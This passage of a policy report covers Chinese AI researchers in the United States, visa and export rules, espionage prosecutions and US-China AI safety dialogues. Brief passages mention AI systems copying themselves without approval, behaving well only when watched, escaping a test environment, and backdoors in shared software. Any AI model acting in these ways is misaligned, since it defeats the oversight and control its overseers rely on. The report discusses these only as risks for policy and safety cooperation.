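The objection is strongest against help with warhead design and very weak against help with guarding nuclear material, since a radiation detector at a factory exit does not help a missile crew. The State Department's narrow list of topics in 1994 was defensible on this point. But it left Chinese designers to deal with the danger of an accidental explosion without American advice, in weapons that Hecker's team thought a single mishap could set off.

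## Chinese AI researchers in the United States

Most Chinese AI researchers in the United States came as students admitted by American universities, unlike the Chinese weapons scientists who visited Los Alamos as official guests and then went home. Many of these researchers now have permanent jobs in the United States and help build American AI systems, so sending them away would harm the country far more than cancelling an exchange visit did.

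### How many there are

American universities counted 254,458 students from China in 2025-26, 4 per cent fewer than the year before, according to *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students* (Childs, 2026). The total includes 114,043 graduate students and 61,545 people on Optional Practical Training (OPT), which lets foreign graduates work for a year after their degree, or up to three years in technical fields. The Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) reports that 23.3 per cent of the Chinese students were in mathematics and computing. That is about 59,000 people, most of whom will never do AI research. The number of Chinese students has fallen for six years in a row and is nearly a third below its peak.

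*Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of the Carnegie Endowment (September 2026), is the best recent count of researchers. It traces the careers of more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the most selective in AI. According to Stan's *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (2026), the career histories came from the website where authors submit their papers, and AI tools helped process them, with human checks. Ma and Yang count anyone with a first degree from a Chinese university as "Chinese-origin".

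| Share of authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Chinese-origin, working anywhere | 46% | 57% |
| Chinese-origin authors who work in China | 57% | 69% |

These percentages imply that roughly 1,800 Chinese-origin authors in the sample worked outside China, and that about 3,500 authors of all origins worked in the United States. Chinese-origin researchers could therefore make up as much as half of the US-based authors, though some of the 1,800 worked in Singapore, Europe and elsewhere.

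Conference papers probably understate the American position, because the leading American companies no longer publish much of their best work. 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Washington Post article by Ma, cites figures for two of these companies. In an analysis by The Economist, 15 per cent of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one Chinese degree. On a leaked list, half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China.

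### What "30 to 1" counts

*In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Straits Times in October 2026, described the movement of researchers between the two countries as almost one-way. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, it said, only one in China had made "the opposite journey". IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) reworded this as one researcher moving from the United States to China for every 30 Chinese researchers in America.

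Ma and Yang report that in 2022 there were 46 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for each American-origin researcher in China. They seem to have counted where people worked rather than who moved that year. A scientist from Beijing who goes home after ten years in California is therefore not counted among the American-origin researchers in China.

The study's "net gain" of 2,145 researchers for the United States seems to be the number of authors who worked there minus the number who had taken their first degree there. These groups made up 34 and 13 per cent of a sample of about 10,280 people, a difference of roughly 2,160. The gain built up over decades of migration, although the study presents it as a gain "in 2025".

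The ratio reflects how very few Americans work on AI in China, but it does not measure how many Chinese researchers return home. China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers large research grants, yet few Americans get to learn from the inside how a Chinese AI laboratory works. The young scholars' exchange with Moscow involved roughly equal numbers from each side, though the two sides did not get equal access.

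### Who stays

To measure returns, a study has to follow the same people over time. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, did this with an older sample of 675 authors from 175 randomly chosen papers at the 2019 NeurIPS conference. Exactly 100 of them had a first degree from China and were studying or working at American institutions. Six years later:

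- 87 were still at American institutions: 41 in companies, 40 as professors and 6 in doctoral or postdoctoral positions.
- 10 were at Chinese companies or universities.
- 3 were at institutions in other countries.

The sample had only 100 people, so the true share that left for Chinese institutions could plausibly be from about 5 to 18 per cent. Sheehan and Zhuang also classified employers by headquarters, so someone at an American company's laboratory in Beijing would count as having stayed. Still, the result is close to the long-standing stay rate of about 90 per cent among Chinese students who take American doctorates. It held through a pandemic, several prosecutions of Chinese scientists and a collapse in flights between the two countries.

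The ten who went to Chinese institutions were unusually important. Two founded companies, two became leaders at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot AI in 2023. Its Kimi models are among the best that anyone can download.

Hoover Institution (2026) studied the 356 people who wrote the main papers of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found that most of those trained in the United States had returned to China. This seems to point the other way, but people who write papers for a Chinese company are bound to include many returnees. A more useful finding is that over half of the 356 had never held a position outside China. A Chinese laboratory can now build a leading model mostly with people trained at home, so a returnee adds less than one would have ten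 years ago.

The United States therefore appears to be losing future arrivals faster than researchers who are already there. However, the rise from 57 to 69 per cent in the share of Chinese-origin authors working in China could mean either that more students turned down America or that Chinese universities trained many more researchers who would never have left. As IANS notes, recent American visa limits may not show up in these figures yet, because most of the researchers counted chose where to study years ago.

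### Why the Soviet programmes are a poor match

About 2,000 Soviet scholars came to the United States through the main academic exchanges over 27 years. More than fifty times as many Chinese graduate students study in the country in a single year. The Soviet state nominated its visitors, sometimes gave them intelligence tasks, and expected them to return. Most Chinese applicants choose their own university and subject, and many hope to stay.

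The nearest equivalent to a Soviet exchange visitor is a student funded by the China Scholarship Council, a government body that normally requires its scholars to return to China and work there for two years. American universities fund many other Chinese doctoral students.

A Chinese engineer who spends her career at Google gives the United States the benefit of her Chinese education and takes little technical knowledge and no safety norms back to China. The minority who return might bring both careful habits and training methods to Chinese laboratories, so a host country cannot easily spread safety practices without also spreading technical knowledge.

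Beijing still has some power over researchers who stay in the United States. China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and officials can pressure their relatives. American advocates of restriction often cite this law. It is evidence that the Chinese government could ask for help, but not of how often it asks AI researchers or how many agree.

### American rules in late 2026

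The oldest current bar is a presidential proclamation of May 2020 that keeps out Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian technology to strengthen its armed forces. Undergraduates are exempt. In 2021 researchers at Georgetown University estimated that it could block 3,000 to 5,000 graduate students a year. The Cold War reviewers looked at what a visitor planned to study. This rule depends heavily on where an applicant has studied or worked, so it can exclude someone with a harmless project and admit someone with a sensitive one.

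In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or "studying in critical fields" (Ambrose, *US to 'Aggressively Revoke' Visas Held by Chinese Students*, 2025). Officials would also examine new applications from China and Hong Kong more closely (Axios, *U.S. to begin revoking visas for Chinese students*, 2025). Three months later President Trump said the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students, more than twice the current number.

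In July 2026 the administration issued a rule to limit how long foreign students could stay, saying it would reduce visa fraud and improve national security (Quaggin, *US to toughen up visa regulations for Chinese journalists, foreign students*, 2026). The limit was four years, but an American doctorate in computer science usually takes longer, so many students would have needed an extension halfway through their research. A federal judge blocked the rule on 14 September (CGTN, *US judge blocks new stay limits for foreign students, journalists*, 2026), and the lawsuit continues.

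Work authorization has also become more expensive. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on many new applications for H-1B visas, the main route for skilled foreign workers. The White House's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2026) followed a year later, and Stan reports that the administration has also proposed a fee of $103,265. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security proposed charging universities $70,000 for each student's first OPT application and $30,000 for an extension, according to the Chinese news service 中国侨网 (2026). These charges apply to every nationality. They fall hardest on universities and small companies, while a leading AI company could easily afford them for someone it really wants.

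Export law covers what a foreigner may learn after arriving. It still treats sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreigner as an export, the principle that officials raised over Qi Yulu's studies in Minnesota in 1981. An employer applies this "deemed export" rule roughly as follows:

1. The employer checks whether the technology is on the control list. Published information and fundamental research are exempt.
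2. If it is on the list, the employer checks the person's status. Permanent residents and refugees count as Americans for this purpose.
3. If the person is on a temporary visa, the employer checks whether sending the technology to that person's country would need a licence.
4. If it would, the employer has to get a licence or keep the person away from that technology.

The deemed export rule leaves out much of the know-how inside AI companies, which they protect themselves as trade secrets. When the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips in 2022 and 2023, it exempted deemed exports of the related technology, which let American chip companies keep their Chinese engineers. In January 2025 it issued controls on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most powerful unpublished models, but that May it said it would withdraw the controls.

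Companies may decline to sponsor a visa or to apply for an export licence, but they may not reject a permanent resident for coming from China. In 2024 the Financial Times reported that Google, OpenAI and other firms had tightened their vetting of staff because of worries about Chinese espionage. OpenAI later restricted which employees could see its most sensitive projects. Such limits apply to everyone, so the company does not have to guess who is disloyal.

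Official cooperation has narrowed as well. The two governments first signed a science and technology agreement in 1979, and in December 2024 they extended it for five years. The new version covers only basic research between government agencies and excludes AI and other critical technologies. Limits on US federal research funding increasingly forbid professors in the two countries to write papers together, though the agreement itself does not.

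### Chinese rules

China also restricts travel. Staff at state institutions often need permission to go abroad. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, for fear that they would reveal secrets or be detained. Other reports said that DeepSeek had taken some employees' passports. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had barred two founders of Manus from leaving the country while officials reviewed the AI company's sale to Meta.

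The Soviet Union also kept many scientists at home, but its restrictions mostly covered state employees, whereas China now treats some private entrepreneurs as holders of national secrets. Each government worries that its own people will give too much away. If an American laboratory invited a senior DeepSeek engineer, Beijing might block the visit before Washington did.

### What people have taken

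American prosecutors have shown that people can steal AI technology from the inside. The clearest cases come from Google and from companies working on self-driving cars:

| Person and employer | What he took, or is accused of taking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | More than 2,000 pages on its AI chips and the software that links them | A jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets |
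| Xiaolang Zhang, Apple | Circuit-board plans for its car project, along with hardware | He pleaded guilty in 2022 and received 120 days in prison |
| Weibao Wang, Apple | Source code for the car project | He flew to China in 2018 on the day agents searched his home; prosecutors announced charges in 2023 |
| Guangzhi Cao, Tesla | Source code for its driver-assistance system | He admitted copying it but denied passing it on; Tesla sued and settled in 2021 |

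Between 2022 and 2023, Linwei Ding copied text from Google's internal files into the notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. During that time he was dealing with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded. He told potential investors that he could reproduce Google's computing platform. To convict him, prosecutors had to prove that he stole the files and intended to benefit China, but not that anyone had built anything from them.

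All four cases involve files, but copying files is easier to detect than learning because it leaves a record, so files may not be the main thing China gains from returning researchers. Learning is also generally legal. California refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a researcher can leave an American AI company and immediately join a Chinese one, knowing from years of experience which training runs failed. She breaks the law only if she takes or discloses specific secrets, so the courts deal with crude thefts and rarely with tacit knowledge.

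The files Linwei Ding stole from Google could have saved a competitor significant time, since Google had not published them. Better internal controls could have stopped him without removing any other Chinese employee. A company can block uploads, limit who opens which files and notice when someone copies hundreds of pages, but it has no comparable way to stop employees from leaving with what they remember.

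Visa screening cannot prevent transfers of technology that don't involve an employee. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, in order to train their own models on the answers.

### What the China Initiative cost

In November 2018 the Justice Department started the China Initiative to fight economic espionage. Prosecutors increasingly charged professors with failing to disclose Chinese employment or funding. In December 2021 an MIT Technology Review database listed 77 cases with 148 defendants. Nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted or had pleaded guilty by then. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the main economic espionage law.

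Several of the Justice Department's China Initiative cases against academics failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022. The department ended the initiative the next month, saying it had created a harmful perception of bias.

Yu Xie and colleagues (2023), in "Caught in the crossfire", surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities just before and after the China Initiative ended. Seventy-two per cent did not feel safe as researchers in the United States, 61 per cent had thought about leaving, and 45 per cent of those who had held federal grants now avoided applying for them. Frightened people were more likely to answer such a survey, so these shares are probably too high for all scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Far more people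 also think about leaving than actually leave. Publication records in the same study showed that more than 1,400 scientists of Chinese descent moved from American to Chinese institutions in 2021, about a fifth more than in 2020, but the pandemic and better jobs in China explain some of that rise.

Studies with comparison groups are more convincing. "Building a Wall Around Science" (Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues, 2024) used researchers' CVs and publications to compare ethnically Chinese students and scientists with others before and after tensions rose. Between 2016 and 2019 the Chinese students became 16 per cent less likely to enter an American doctoral programme, and those who enrolled became only 4 per cent less likely to stay afterwards. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead. The productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States fell by 2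 to 6 per cent.

This fits the AI data well, because the damage was again larger among people deciding whether to come to the United States than among those who had already come. The damage also began before the China Initiative, so the initiative cannot have caused all of it.

Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues (2024) studied a related campaign, in which the National Institutes of Health investigated foreign ties among the medical researchers it funded. They followed more than 113,000 American scientists from 2010 to 2021. Those who had worked with Chinese colleagues became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues from other countries, especially when the team took citations into account.

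Research in China also suffered. Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2023) compared Chinese researchers who had previously worked with Americans to those who had worked with Europeans. After 2018, the average quality of the first group's papers and co-authors fell. An official who wants to slow Chinese science could reasonably count that as a success. But none of these studies measured espionage, so they do not show whether the China Initiative prevented enough theft to justify the harm it caused.

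### Qian Xuesen

People who oppose such campaigns often cite Qian Xuesen. He came to the United States in 1935, became one of the country's best rocket scientists at the California Institute of Technology, and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1945 the American military sent him to Germany to question captured rocket engineers.

In June 1950 the US government withdrew Qian Xuesen's security clearance, alleging that he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s. When he tried to leave for China, officials seized his papers and held him for about two weeks. Immigration authorities then ordered his deportation, but other officials kept him from leaving because he knew too much. He was never charged with spying, but he spent five years under restrictions in Los Angeles, where he taught and wrote a textbook on control engineering. The government let him leave in 1955, during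 talks in Geneva over Americans held in China.

Dan Kimball, a former secretary of the navy, called forcing Qian out of the United States "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Qian became head of China's new missile research academy in 1956. China launched its first missile in 1960, tested one with a nuclear warhead in 1966 and put a satellite into orbit in 1970.

Kimball assumed Qian would otherwise have stayed, and there is decent evidence for that. Qian had visited China in 1947 and returned to the United States, and in 1949 he applied for American citizenship. Chinese accounts say he always meant to go back to China, but he had good reason to say so once he lived there.

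China's gain is harder to judge. Its first missile was a copy of a Soviet one, built with help from Soviet engineers. Qian's knowledge of American rockets was five years old when he arrived, which was the purpose of the delay. His larger contribution was to plan the programme, persuade leaders that it was possible and teach young engineers, most of whom knew nothing about missiles. The delay did little to reduce his value in this work. After the Soviet advisers left in 1960, China needed the engineers he had taught.

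China would have gained foreign-trained weapons scientists even if Washington had treated Qian well. Deng Jiaxian, who later led the design of China's nuclear weapons, went home within days of finishing a physics doctorate at Purdue University in 1950, though nobody had pressured him to leave. Most of the 23 scientists whom China honoured in 1999 for their work on its bombs, missiles and satellite had studied abroad, and many had left their host countries willingly.

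So suspicion can drive scientists to take their expertise abroad, as it probably did with Qian, and the same risk exists today. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist convicted in 2021 of lying to the American government about his Chinese ties, now directs a research institute in Shenzhen, according to *China lures away at least 105 American scientific minds* (2026), a reposted New York Post article. But not everyone who feels unwelcome goes to China. The physicist Yao Shunyu left Anthropic in 2025, partly because of what he considered its anti-Chinese statements, and joined Google DeepMind.

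An AI researcher's specific secrets would become outdated much faster than Qian's did. A training method may lose most of its value in a year or two, so a waiting period between jobs could protect it with far less harm than five years of confinement. A waiting period would not stop the researcher from taking the skill of running a laboratory to a new employer.

### The argument over visas

The case for tighter limits rests on Beijing's power over its citizens and the value of what they can now learn. A Fox News opinion article, *If China targeted our elections, why reward it with 600,000 student visas?* (2026), argues that universities offer "enormous espionage opportunities" and calls for major cuts in Chinese student visas. It responds to Trump's accusation that China stole American voter files, which has little to do with students. A better argument is that a few people at a leading AI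 company may know something worth billions of dollars to a rival, and neither the company nor the FBI can tell in advance which of them will leave.

According to 凤凰网, Ma takes the opposite view and wants the government to repeal the 2020 proclamation because rapid American progress in AI depends heavily on Chinese researchers. American universities and technology companies, which benefit from a large supply of skilled applicants, also want it repealed, but the stay rates support Ma's argument.

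Suppose the United States admits 100 researchers like those of 2019, and 87 stay and 10 go to China. By a rough calculation that ignores the other three, admitting them is worthwhile unless each person who goes to China does more than 8.7 times as much harm as each person who stays does good. If the United States refuses all 100 and they work in China instead, Chinese laboratories have 90 more researchers than if the United States had admitted them, though with less training.

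The cases that worry security officials most are not visible in the averages. One person who leaves with an unpublished method could outweigh the benefit of dozens of ordinary careers, and the founder of a company like Moonshot may do so without taking any secrets. The benefit also depends on researchers continuing to stay. CNA's *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026), a Financial Times commentary, says that more Chinese entrepreneurs now see better opportunities at home. If the share leaving rose from 10 to 30 per cent and the other 70 per cent stayed, the break-even figure would fall from 8.7 to about 2.3.

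This favours protecting secrets within companies over restricting entry at the border. A visa officer has to judge a 22-year-old applicant who knows no secrets and may not learn any for years. An AI company knows which employees work on its most valuable methods and can restrict access, pay people to wait before joining a competitor, or watch for unusual copying. These measures would have caught Linwei Ding more reliably than the 2020 proclamation, which targets students and researchers with military ties. Visa refusals still make sense for applicants paid by the Chinese armed forces, since no American employer could remove that conflict of interest.

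Broad limits also reduce what Americans learn about Chinese laboratories, where few Americans work. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes Li, an analyst at the RSIS research institute in Singapore, who expects famous researchers and founders to keep crossing borders while students and mid-career engineers find it harder. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li said. Papers and downloadable models will still move between the two countries, but fewer people in either country will have worked with the engineers who made them.

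## AI safety contacts between China and the United States, and what can be shared

Engineers who move between the two countries take know-how with them, whether or not anyone planned it. Contacts about AI safety are more deliberate and involve far fewer people. They consist mainly of joint papers, private meetings between experts, visits lasting a few days and, in 2026, talks between the two governments.

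### Papers, private meetings and a visit to OpenAI

American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) report in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, and has stayed ahead. But Americans write most of their safety papers without a foreign co-author, so papers written with Chinese colleagues are a minority of the field. The count stops before 2023, so it does not show the effect of the latest American limits on working with Chinese institutions.

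The best-known track two dialogue is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023. It brings together senior scientists such as Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing. In March 2024 they agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval. In Venice that September, they called for research on how to verify what countries and companies say about their AI systems. Experts from both countries also contributed to an international scientific report on AI safety, which Britain led and 30 countries supported. Reviewing published research together is about the safest form of contact, since nobody has to reveal anything new.

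In October 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI, a safety group based in Beijing, visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical staff on China's approach to AI safety. The group also met technology companies in New York and Washington and attended an invitation-only conference in Berkeley (Maxwell, 2026, *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*). Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions that Concordia hosted. The Americans particularly wanted to know whether China would slow its development of advanced AI if the United States did the same, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks.

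Answers to those questions could matter a great deal to American policy, and a visitor can give them without seeing any code. But Concordia doesn't build leading models or speak for the Chinese government, so its staff can report what Chinese developers think but cannot make commitments on their behalf.

### The official talks, May to November 2026

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The next serious attempt at cooperation came at the Beijing summit in May 2026. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the two governments would write a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models.

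Two months later, the governments had announced few details of the new talks, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). By mid-September, they had still signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. President Trump said publicly that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", while Xi Jinping called for keeping it under human control. Roytburg (2026) concluded in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump's public position and his government's private diplomacy did not fully match.

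At the summit in Washington that week, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The American text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers to a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using the Trump administration's name for AI, while the Chinese text refers to an "AI" dialogue. A more serious gap is that neither side explained which incidents would count or what a warning would contain, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

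On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days later Jensen Huang, head of the American chip company Nvidia, resigned after revelations of affairs, one with an alleged Chinese spy. *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (MacCarthy, 2026) predicted that the scandal would bring tighter chip controls but would not stop the safety talks.

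Both predictions largely came true. The Commerce Department moved to tighten the controls on 16 November, and Trump and Xi still discussed AI in Shenzhen three days later. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, he first applied this to "any military decisions" and later only to launching a "major military operation". The second version would leave each side free to automate many smaller decisions. Neither version requires the two sides to verify each other's compliance.

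Bessent did not list an exchange of testing methods among the results. By early December, neither government appeared to have published an account of a separate session of the dialogue. Trump also rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

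These results are modest, but they came quickly by Cold War standards. The American and Soviet governments took five years after Kosygin's refusal at Glassboro to agree on a missile defence treaty. An AI incident channel is also much easier to agree on than such a treaty, because it does not limit what either country builds. None of the announced results provides for researchers from one country to work in the other's laboratories.

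### Has contact changed what Chinese developers do?

Chinese safety documents increasingly resemble Western ones. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies promised to publish frameworks for identifying and managing severe risks. Later that year, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments drawn up by a think tank under China's industry ministry. In November 2026, a committee linked to China's internet regulator published a report on the most advanced AI that used Western terms and ways of assessing threats, according to MacCarthy.

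The clearest case for the influence of contact is a framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory published with Concordia in July 2025. Like American companies' frameworks, it sets warning levels for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Concordia regularly talks to Western specialists, so it may have helped the laboratory decide which parts of those frameworks to adopt. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already published theirs online, so the Shanghai staff could have read them without meeting anyone.

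In a smaller case that is easier to trace, foreign reviewers led DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, to tell the public more about one of its models. When *Nature* reviewed the company's paper on R1 in 2025, the reviewers asked for more information, and DeepSeek added details about the model's training data and safety. The review did not affect the decision to release R1, which was already available eight months before the paper came out.

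Other evidence suggests that the influence was limited. Zhipu, a Beijing company, promised to publish a framework by February 2025 when it joined the Seoul commitments, but it was not among the twelve companies whose frameworks the American evaluation group METR compared that year.

Chinese developers had other reasons to do more testing:

- **Chinese law:** since August 2023, companies offering chatbots to the Chinese public have needed a security assessment. A 2024 standard lists 31 risks and calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Much of this concerns banned political content, but a company that has to build a testing team for one purpose can use it for others.
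- **Foreign customers:** Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service, Maxwell notes, and the Trump administration is considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. A Chinese developer that wants such customers has a commercial reason to publish safety results.
- **The technology itself:** concern rose in both countries after Anthropic released Mythos in April 2026, a model with unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to Chow. Chinese officials did not need an American colleague to explain why that was worrying.

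Similar wording is weak evidence in any case. Roytburg pointed out that Xi's September remark about human control closely resembled what speakers had told the United Nations Security Council the day before. But China's government had already used almost the same phrase in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023.

None of these examples shows a Chinese developer delaying or changing a model after running a test it had learned from foreign colleagues, which would be stronger evidence. Siegfried Hecker could judge the effect of American training at the civilian nuclear institute in Beijing by visiting its laboratories over many years. Few American AI specialists have had that kind of access to a Chinese developer, so American specialists mostly have to judge by what the developers publish.

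### Four ways that cooperation could go wrong

Bucknall and colleagues examined which kinds of AI safety research carry an acceptable risk if rivals share them. They identified four dangers. Joint work could make everyone's AI systems more powerful. It could help the rival in particular to catch up. It could expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid. It could also let someone do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides use.

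They then applied these dangers to four areas of research:

| Area | More powerful AI for everyone | Help for the rival | Exposure of secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about AI systems | Unlikely in most cases | Low if the parties check only what both already know | Possible: chip designs, data centre security | A backdoor could let one side fake compliance |
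| Protocols: agreed procedures and definitions | Very low | Very low | Low if the parties avoid sensitive subjects | Little directly, though states may bend standards to their advantage |
| Infrastructure: shared software and computers | Possible, because the tools have many uses | Possible, but easier to notice on a shared system | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misuse of computers; backdoors |
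| Evaluation: testing what systems can do | Mostly indirect | Possible: methods that bring out a model's full ability | High for weapons and hacking, low for bias | Low for shared test questions, higher for joint testing |

They judged verification and protocols to be easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluation. These are reasoned judgements, not measurements, and they leave out how large the benefits of cooperation in each area would be. Two of the authors worked at the Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues, so they had some interest in finding subjects that rivals could discuss. However, their coverage of the dangers is fair, and they did not claim to have found the most suitable areas.

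Risk can vary more within an area than between areas. Jointly testing whether a model makes false statements is much safer than jointly testing how well it can design a virus, yet both are evaluations. The paper also distinguishes coordination, in which countries pursue an agreed goal separately, from collaboration, in which they work together. Agreeing on the definition of an AI incident is coordination, whereas a visiting researcher collaborates every day and learns from colleagues. The ranking is therefore a better guide for diplomats choosing a topic than for a laboratory deciding whether to take a visitor.

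### Where safety research also builds stronger systems

**Verification** includes checking how much computing power someone used to train a model. Suppose two countries agree that no training run may exceed 10²⁶ calculations. A company has 10,000 chips, each able to do 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and trains for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Even if every chip ran perfectly, the total could not exceed

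10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁵ calculations.

That is under the limit, so an inspector needs to know only the number and type of chips and the length of the run.

With a limit of 5 × 10²⁵, this simple check would not be enough. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and the company might say that it used only 40 per cent of their capacity, or about 3.1 × 10²⁵. To confirm this, the inspector would need detailed records of how the chips worked together. A rival that managed only 25 per cent could learn from those records how to get up to 60 per cent more training out of its own chips. Checking a stricter limit can therefore reveal more about how to build strong systems, unless engineers design a check that confirms the total while hiding the records.

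**Evaluation** methods shared with a rival may also show it how to improve its models. To find out whether a model is dangerous, testers need to draw out its hidden abilities and see the best it can do, not just its first attempt. In an example that Bucknall and colleagues describe, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built the same instruction into their products. A good test of a dangerous skill can also give a developer a target to train towards.

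Much evaluation work avoids this problem. Britain's AI institute gives away Inspect, a software package for running tests, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation offers a similar one. Rivals could also work on detecting when a model did well only because it had seen the test questions in training, which would make everyone's results more reliable without requiring anyone to share dangerous questions.

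**Interpretability**, which Bucknall and colleagues did not assess, is the study of how a model works inside. It could help people detect a model that behaves well only when watched. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a language model that find an earlier appearance of a word and copy what came after it. Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues then used a test based on this copying to find out why a kind of model that needs less computation performed worse than the standard one. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), they presented an improved design that could process long texts faster.

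Most interpretability research is about existing models, and much of it is public, so not all of it is sensitive. The risk is higher when researchers study an unreleased model, because an explanation of why it works so well could be very close to instructions for building one like it.

**Training methods** overlap with capability the most. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, works roughly like this:

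1. People compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one.
2. Engineers train a second model to give each answer a score that predicts those choices.
3. They adjust the first model so that its answers score higher, while keeping it from drifting too far from how it wrote before.

The scores usually follow a simple rule:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

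If A scores two points higher than B, the rule predicts that people will choose A about 88 per cent of the time.

This method can teach a model to refuse to help build a bomb, but it can also make the model far more useful. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than 100 times its size. The people comparing answers don't have to care about safety, and if officers made the comparisons, the model would learn to give answers that officers liked.

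### Talking without sharing technology

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* proposes avoiding the overlap by limiting experts' talks to subjects such as incident reporting. For example, experts could report that a model had escaped its test environment, when this happened and what precautions others should take, without describing how the model was trained.

The incident channel announced in September follows this approach but lacks the definitions it needs to work. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries agree on what an AI incident is, how serious it has to be to be reported, and who should receive which details. Without such an agreement, an American company that loses control of a model for an hour might think the event too minor to report, and Beijing might later treat the silence as deception.

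RAND's proposal is limited because passing on complex safety knowledge requires people to work closely together, as Jeffrey Ding argued from the nuclear cases. A Chinese laboratory could learn from incident reports that a certain kind of test had failed, but its staff would not learn from them how to run a better one.

Opponents of exchange want to avoid even that close work, partly because they are concerned about theft. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). But a ban on visits would not stop theft over the internet.

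A better argument against hosting Chinese researchers is that Americans can publish any safety method they want China to have, and Chinese researchers will read it. Hosting someone then adds only what the papers leave out, which is mostly tacit knowledge. In AI, safety experiments and model training often depend on the same know-how, such as how to clean the data or notice early that a run is failing. A visitor takes that knowledge home with her, and her government can ask for all of it. Chinese companies also release many of their models for anyone to download, so an improvement she brings back could reach people whom neither government controls. On this view, the United States should publish its safety research, keep a line open for emergencies and host no Chinese researchers.

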